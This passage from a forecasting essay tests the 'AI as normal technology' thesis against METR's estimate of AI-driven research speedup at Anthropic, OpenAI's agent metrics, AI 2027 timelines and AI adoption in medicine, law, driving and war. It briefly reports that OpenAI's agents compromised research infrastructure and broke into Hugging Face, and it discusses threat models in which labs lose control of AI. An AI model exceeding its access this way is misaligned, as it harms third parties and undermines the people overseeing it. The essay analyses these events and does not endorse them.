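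The test is harder than it sounds, because the customer pays for the mistakes. If a booking takes 30 steps and the assistant must get 99 of 100 bookings right, it can make only about one uncorrected error in 3,000 steps. It could meet that standard by asking the customer to confirm the date, airport and price before it pays. Most people would probably accept this, since a human travel agent asks too. But an assistant that needs the customer to check every page is a collaborator in Narayanan's sense and saves much less time.

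Growth in the use of Codex does not show that any agent meets this standard, so the Paris test is still unresolved. A failure in 2026 would not favour either side, since both allowed for failure as late as 2029. Success would be more informative, because Narayanan said that a dependable general-purpose assistant by the end of 2026 was one of the things that would make him reconsider. An assistant that reached that standard in 2027 would miss his deadline but still arrive much sooner than he expected.

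## Is AI speeding up its own development?

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still speed up research if its supervisors lose little by discarding the failures. Whether agents already speed up AI research is the strongest test of the normal-technology thesis available before strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, and the *AI 2027* scenario cannot begin without it.

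The quantity to measure is the research speedup:

speedup = time a given amount of progress takes without AI ÷ time it takes with AI

At a speedup of 2, a company makes a year's progress in six months. If the speedup stayed at 2, progress would be fast but steady. The loop in *AI 2027* requires each better model to raise the speedup further.

### Why automating 90% of research need not make it ten times faster

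Suppose a research project takes ten days: nine to write the code and one to run an experiment on the company's chips. An AI system that writes code ten times as fast cuts the coding to 0.9 days, but the experiment still takes a day. The project now takes 1.9 days, a speedup of 5.3. Even if writing the code took no time, the speedup could not exceed 10.

The limit can be much lower if "90%" refers to tasks rather than time. If AI takes over nine of a project's ten tasks, but the remaining task is an experiment that took half the total time, the project can go at most twice as fast. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* said that the running time of experiments would hold back progress if AI became much better at research.

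This example assumes that researchers do the same work in the same proportions as before. In practice they can change the mix, for instance by using cheap code to test an idea more thoroughly before they spend computing time on it. Kwa (2026), in a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time formerly spent coding)

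Researcher uplift is how much more each researcher gets done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half their time and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa also shows that the rigid version of the example cannot describe Anthropic. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even with code that took no time to write, researchers who had spent half their time coding could only double their other work and use twice as much code. Code output rose eightfold, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code has little value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa adds that AI may write longer code for the same job, and that researchers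 now build conveniences they would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

More productive researchers still have to share the company's chips. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to turn uplift into speedup:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Holding computing power constant isolates AI's contribution. An uplift of 2.5 then gives a speedup of about 1.7, and a speedup of 2 requires an uplift of about 3.5.

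Claims about productivity therefore sound more dramatic than the research speedups they imply. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic staff survey reported a fourfold gain in output. The formula converts that into a speedup of 2.1, but in April the company described its overall progress as well short of doubled. The survey is probably weaker evidence than the April statement. A fourfold gain would mean that AI helped as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats as very unlikely. METR (2026) had also found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used to argue that its models were far from automating research, provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

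### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November, METR, an outside group with access to Anthropic's data, published a better estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but the company gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

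METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the increase were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it extends to other work. The Scripps News headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is therefore somewhat broader than the evidence.

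The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not the analyst's choices. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

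Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also simply have accelerated more than other companies.

A jump in capability might come from one unusually good model and never recur, whereas a self-improvement loop would steepen the trend in its early stages. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, a more capable family of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, and no other change in pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data fit a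 jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Applying the same share to the estimate for all developers gives about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026. The result is therefore either alarming or roughly what a well-informed observer had predicted, depending on which estimate is used.

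Kwa's note is a partial check on the speedup of 1.7, which by Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of about 2.6. Kwa inferred an uplift of 2.5 from the amount of code. The agreement is encouraging because the two estimates use different data. But Kwa's estimate covers April to June, when Anthropic's models were weaker. If the uplift was already 2.5 then, it should have been higher by October.

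In its assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

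Readers cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. METR's access terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

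Bot Mutiny reports two other weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer during those talks, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed both, and admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

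Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it announced that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the private version of the same document, put its central estimate of the speedup at just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

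METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, because METR's staff saw the data and published the reasons they might be wrong. They are more confident that Anthropic has sped up than that AI is the reason. The public evidence alone supports some acceleration, but it would be hard to reach 80% without trusting METR's judgement of confidential documents.

### Activity and progress at OpenAI

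OpenAI publishes more raw figures about its research than Anthropic does, but many of them measure effort rather than results. In its September report, OpenAI estimated that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

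Agents repeat themselves and fail often, so three days of their work is worth less than three days of a colleague's. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of progress, and it reached a record in August. However, OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Staff were also asking fewer questions in a main technical-support channel, and one team stopped holding its sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments. This suggests that agents had removed a real but mundane source of delay.

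Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue. OpenAI itself expects progress to speed up by less than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. Planning and computing time would then limit the speedup, as the one-day experiment does in the two-stage example.

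In November, OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs were its own version of the Epoch index, lines of code, and experiments. Lines of code and experiments don't show whether the models improved. In September, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Results varied widely around that average. They had predicted that the best system would score 85% on a version of SWE-Bench by mid-2025, and it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about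 $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecast of AI's contribution to AI research was too high. By February 2026, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year only about matched the level they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

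Their dates then began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made only small changes.

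METR's assessment changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived a speedup of 1.7 from it and estimated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

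The team published the results of several methods for dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the speedup gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
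| Projection of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. The full model is also very sensitive to how the speedup reached 1.7. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the overall conclusion.

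In these results, AI is behind the scenario on most measures but apparently ahead on the speedup of research. One possible explanation is that AI can speed up research a great deal without being as capable as the scenario assumed, perhaps because researchers can easily discard bad work. Another is that METR's estimate is too high. If the true speedup is 1.3, the claim that events are ahead of schedule loses its main support.

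The team has now made a forecast that will largely prove right or wrong by the end of 2027. But a definition based on what a company would prefer to do is hard to check, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers just to test it.

METR's result surprised almost everyone, including the people who had predicted something like it. The most aggressive forecaster gave it less than a 4% chance, and it is evidence for the abnormal-technology view only if Narayanan and Kapoor would have given it even less. They probably would have, since in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. But they also expected automation in AI research to increase gradually, and a 1.7-fold speedup doesn't rule that out.

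### Will the speedup keep growing?

A fast pace of development leads to an intelligence explosion only if the loop of AI helping to develop better AI strengthens itself. In such an explosion, AI would improve ever faster until it far surpassed people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must produce more research in total, and more research must produce better AI. The question is whether the whole loop can accelerate without more computing power.

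Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of progress doubles the research labour that AI supplies, while computing power stays the same. By Greenblatt's formula, total research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, the next one arrives in about 8 months, the one after that in under 6, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit.

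If good ideas become scarcer, so that each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the next doubling takes about 16 months and the one after that about 22. Progress slows down even though AI is still improving itself. In this example, progress speeds up only if the research needed grows less than 1.46-fold from one doubling to the next. A speedup of 1.7 today is compatible with a larger or smaller increase than that.

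Davidson thinks METR's assessment makes an explosion moderately more likely. He now sees a much stronger link from better AI to more labour than he did before, but only a slightly stronger one from labour to total research. Some economists had argued that a shortage of computing power would cancel almost any gain from extra labour, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute. But the shortage could still appear later, once labour is so plentiful that all researchers and agents are waiting for chips. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects the full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which he believes society could not handle.

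The argument against severe bottlenecks therefore depends on METR's guess about what caused the acceleration. If AI produced only a small part of it, then whether abundant labour can make up for scarce compute has not yet been tested, and the economists could still be right. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI's role must explain the faster progress some other way. If the explanation is that the same amount of research now yields better models than it used to, then the last link in the loop, from research to better models, is stronger.

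Computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply research effort by about 1.6 annually even without help from AI. Much of the money for this growth comes from customers, so it depends on the rest of the economy. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If businesses adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, revenue could eventually limit how many chips the laboratories can buy, and so slow research.

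Naam doubts that the feedback loop in AI development is getting stronger, based on what agents do inside OpenAI and Google. His figures suggest diminishing returns from using agents more. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's researchers went from using agents modestly to running several days of agent work for each day of their own, but the length of task that agents could complete reliably (80% of the time) barely grew.

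That argument holds only if a lack of dependable agents is what limits AI research. If researchers mainly need many cheap attempts, the length of tasks that agents complete half the time matters more, and that length more than doubled. The two kinds of evidence also cover different companies, since Naam's data leave out Anthropic and METR did not assess OpenAI's speedup.

Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone removes the limits outside the laboratory, and his argument does not depend on Naam being right. It does assume that those limits would hold against much more capable systems, and that AI would have to get past them before it could cause dangerous consequences. The AI Futures Project rejects both assumptions. It expects superintelligent systems to find ways around institutions, and it thinks people could lose control of AI inside the laboratories before most of the economy has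 changed at all.

Laboratories face some self-imposed limits. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for about two weeks. When it tightened security on its Astra models in August, the computing power devoted to them in the training runs it analysed fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Such restrictions can slow work on one system much more than they slow a company's research as a whole.

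Narayanan had told Cotra that company records could change his mind if they showed AI rapidly gaining authority. METR's assessment is the closest an outsider has come to seeing such records. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from it that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". But the published evidence is about how fast the research goes, and Narayanan had asked who directs it. At OpenAI, at least, people still set the priorities and decide which models to train and release.

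## Are high-stakes fields still slow to rely on AI?

Doctors, judges and drivers usually can't undo a mistake as easily as researchers at an AI company can throw away an agent's bad work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits outside AI systems to be strongest in these fields, and they predicted in their essay that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

The prediction is mainly about people handing decisions over to AI, as a passenger in a driverless taxi does, rather than getting its help with a task such as summarising new research.

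### Old statistics and a sepsis alarm

The prediction grew out of earlier work by the same two researchers. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision on it. For example, courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. These 47 systems are the roughly 50 uses that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most relied on decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked facts. Developers rarely used newer methods such as random forests, and none used transformers.

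However, a simple method can still make the decision. The lender Upstart claimed to have fully automated more than 75% of its loan decisions, according to Wang and colleagues, and the makers of Velogica, a life insurance tool, claimed that human underwriters handled fewer than 5% of applications. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and the cabinet resigned as a result. The study is therefore good evidence that organisations are slow to adopt modern methods, but not that they are slow to automate decisions.

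Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why caution is justified is a tool from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study, found an AUC of 0.63.

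The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays that involved sepsis, or 67%, according to a press summary from the American research institute NHLBI. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap. But the tool also had a basic flaw, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This meant it partly "predicted" cases a doctor had already recognised.

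The example supports the prediction less well than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the failure on the difficulty of testing complex models. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version was a form of logistic regression. The essay treats regression as an old, simple technique, in contrast to complex ones. Hundreds of hospitals also installed the tool within about four years of its release, without waiting for outside tests. This counts against the essay's claim that nobody had yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation.

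Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a more complex method, gradient-boosted decision trees. By August 2025, healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using it. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the original at every site. It still raised many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, the results for every 1,000 visits were roughly these:

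- 41 patients had sepsis
- The model caught 25 of them and missed 16
- It also flagged about 160 patients who did not have sepsis

The new method reached those hospitals in about three years, not decades. But it only prompts doctors or nurses to take a closer look, and they still make the decisions. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model four years after researchers showed that it performed poorly. Slow diffusion can keep a bad tool in use, so it is not always a safeguard.

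### What doctors use AI for

The AI Futures Project considers tools like Epic's outdated technology from the 2010s and points instead to the chatbots that professionals have started using on their own. Its main figure comes from a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% used AI in their practice in at least one way, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

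| What doctors use AI for in their practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Three times as many doctors now use AI to keep up with research, but the share using it for diagnosis has risen by only five points. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* emphasized that this share rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. It has grown faster since then, and 45% of doctors who considered diagnostic help relevant to their work either already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. Still, five in six doctors did not report using AI for diagnosis at the start of 2026, and those who did could overrule it.

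The figures of 76% and 12% both date from around 2024, so a change in behaviour cannot explain the difference. The wording of the questions probably explains much of it. A doctor who checks a drug interaction with a chatbot could call that clinical decision-making but not help with diagnosis. The association also asked what doctors had incorporated into their practice, and a doctor who only occasionally checks a hunch with a chatbot might not mention it.

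Another sign that the survey may miss informal use is OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of American doctors use its medical AI tool every day, reported in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), an article from the association's news service. In the survey, only 39% said they used AI for research summaries at all. Either the company's estimate is too high or many doctors did not report their use.

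Doctors' answers about what holds them back fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because doctors want assurances that better models alone would not provide. When asked which regulatory action would make them more likely to adopt AI, they most often ranked clear liability rules first, and 88% considered it important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness.

### Regulators and an AI that renews prescriptions

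The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 331 medical devices with AI in 2025, more than in any previous year, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Its list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, 76% of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). The list shows which devices companies may sell, but it doesn't show whether hospitals use them.

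MedTech Dive reported that none of the devices on the market in September used generative AI "in a regulated way". The chatbots that doctors consult about patients have therefore not gone through FDA review. The FDA has been careful about the products it reviews, but, as the AI Futures Project argues, much of the new use of AI in medicine involves products it doesn't review.

In August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should regulate devices with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible scheme that would rate software on how independently it acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and on how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would need more evidence as either rating increased. The FDA would therefore make roughly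 the distinction the prediction depends on, between AI that helps people with a task and AI that takes it over. According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), the discussion paper changes no policy, and the agency received hundreds of comments on the subject.

The FDA may let some products reach patients before it decides whether to authorize them. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot that allows this for some of these devices, with their safety to be proved later. If the pilot expands, it will show how easily a government can lift one of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

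In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system, from Doctronic, can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)).

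Doctors review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review the decisions only afterwards, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. The AI therefore starts renewing prescriptions without prior review only in the second phase, and the pilot was still in the first phase in August.

In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI would therefore have renewed six or seven prescriptions out of every 100 requests that a doctor would not have. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

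Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its pilot of AI prescription renewals. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation, and that the system may not start new prescriptions, change treatments or handle controlled substances (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). The American College of Physicians opposes renewing any prescription unless a doctor reviews it at the time, because a routine request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse.

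This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. One state, Utah, is testing a narrow and fairly routine decision on a few hundred people, and doctors' organisations are resisting even that. But the legal barrier was not fixed, since Utah removed it for one company by agreement.

### Lawyers and invented cases

The AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a single year. The American Bar Association's 2024 survey found a share of 30%, up from 11% the year before. Both surveys show rapid growth, but neither separates lawyers who use AI to edit emails from those who rely on it to choose their arguments.

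In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers, with preparing a court filing, which takes judgement and where good lawyers disagree. They think automating the second kind of work would change the profession most, and that it is also the hardest to test.

Some lawyers have relied on AI for high-stakes work. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts in several countries have since found invented citations in hundreds of filings. In each, someone used AI output without checking it in a document that could affect the outcome of a case, usually without the approval of a court or client.

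These cases are the critics' best evidence from any of the civilian fields, but they don't show how common the practice is. An opponent can spot an invented citation in minutes, but a weak argument copied from a chatbot looks like any other weak argument. The sanctions also show that the lawyer who signs a filing is still responsible for it.

Courts themselves have been slower to change. The AI Futures Project concedes that language models may not yet decide how long anyone stays in prison, although it thinks they probably influence who goes there. The official tools in criminal cases are still mostly the simple risk scores that Wang and colleagues studied, and a judge makes the final decision.

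### Driving after two decades

Driving is the clearest case of people handing a high-stakes task over to AI completely. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, 11 years after the company began as a Google project. It provided about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, in six American metropolitan areas.

Waymo's safety record is good so far. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Americans together drive that distance in about nine minutes. Someone dies on American roads roughly once every 80 million miles, so the record was too short to compare deaths usefully.

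Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car industry to argue that caution is good for business. They say Waymo has the strongest safety culture and the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using customers as test drivers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo's exceptionally rich parent could afford to wait. But the threat of losing a licence clearly mattered, and it worked without a long list of detailed rules.

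The prediction has held up well in driving. The technology took about two decades to become reliable enough, and driverless taxis still account for a tiny share of travel. Recent growth is harder to call slow, because Waymo's weekly rides rose by more than half in ten months. If Waymo kept up that pace for several more years, driverless taxis would become a common way to get around large American cities, and the industry would no longer be a good example of slow diffusion. Private driving would take longer to change, because people keep cars for many years.

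### The field the essay left out

Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their prediction can't be tested there. This is a large gap, because war is clearly a high-consequence task and the AI Futures Project counts the military among the three groups whose adoption of AI matters most.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The *AI 2027* scenario had placed this in late 2026. The Pentagon later sought to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, which led to a dispute with the company. These contracts are evidence of what the military intends to do, but they don't show how much its officers rely on AI.

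The known military uses go beyond paperwork. Since 2017, the US programme Project Maven has used image recognition to identify objects in drone footage. A US official said in early 2024 that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East, with people checking the results. Later that year, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists.

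If the officers' account is accurate, a military at war delegated life-and-death decisions to AI far more readily than any hospital has delegated prescribing. A single disputed account is weak evidence, but it suggests why the prediction might not extend to war, where delay can also kill and no outside regulator has to approve a system first.

### When informal use should count

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions, a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan has adopted AI, but this doesn't count as diffusion until organisations, laws and norms start to change. The distinction is useful, but it can't be used to settle whether high-stakes fields are slow to rely on AI. If every doctor secretly followed a chatbot's advice, medicine would depend on AI even if no hospital had changed its rules.

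A better test is whether the professional would catch a wrong answer. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about 1,000 difficult cases and gets 50 wrong answers. A doctor who catches 45 of the errors is using the chatbot as an adviser, but one who catches only five is in effect leaving the decision to the chatbot, even though the doctor's name is on the chart. In the second case, informal use should count as risky diffusion into a high-consequence task.

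The same test applies to official systems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve every AI action may become a "rubber stamp". The doctors in Utah rejected about 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, so they were evidently reading them. An officer with 20 seconds per target would hardly have time to review each one.

By this standard, the prediction holds in medicine so far, because most reported use is for research summaries and notes, and in driving, because people handed over the task only after long testing. It holds less well in law, where the rules have barely changed but some lawyers have stopped checking AI's answers. The conclusion about medicine relies on doctors' own reports, and few people would admit in a survey that they no longer check the answers. Hospitals could test this by having doctors treat simulated patients with help from a chatbot that is sometimes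 wrong, then counting how many of its errors end up in the treatment plans.

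## Have governments, courts and companies treated AI like earlier technologies?

Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, using rules written long before chatbots existed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to handle most of AI's harms this way, by adapting existing laws, liability and oversight as problems appear. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if AI is a normal technology, its main harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence would backfire. They also argue that people can keep AI under control without a technical breakthrough. That claim faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face.

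### Resilience or restriction?

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The idea predates the normal-technology thesis, since *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments to prepare society for AI as a complement to limiting what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor largely prefer resilience to limits. They defend this preference in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but thinks AI's risks justify "extraordinary" government action.

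The argument about misuse in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't depend on slow adoption. A criminal with a new hacking tool has no workflows to redesign and no regulator to satisfy, so the obstacles that delay AI's economic effects offer little protection. The danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For example, software that searches other programs for security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders have gained most from it, because they know their own systems better and paid for much of its development. The transition was still rough, and in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down the largest shopping sites.

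Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who got instructions from a chatbot would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments could make the materials harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider restrictions on AI itself brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only a few months. A government that blocked the release of a dangerous model would therefore delay access to similar models by only a few months. To delay it longer, the government would have to license new models, ban some downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. They point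 to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included criminally investigating a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later reversed most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

However, resilience also takes time to build. Suppose a dangerous capability becomes freely available in six months, and a hospital needs three years to replace its insecure software. The hospital is exposed for two and a half years. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, slow organisational change delays AI's benefits. It also delays defences against AI, but it doesn't delay attackers.

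They acknowledge much of this problem, writing that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that governments' work on resilience has been "underwhelming". Even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and transparency, they had seen no concrete federal action in the United States, which they attribute to procedures and veto points that have accumulated over decades. Resilience may still be the best policy, but governments have so far put little of it into practice.

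### How long did cars, aircraft and medicines wait for rules?

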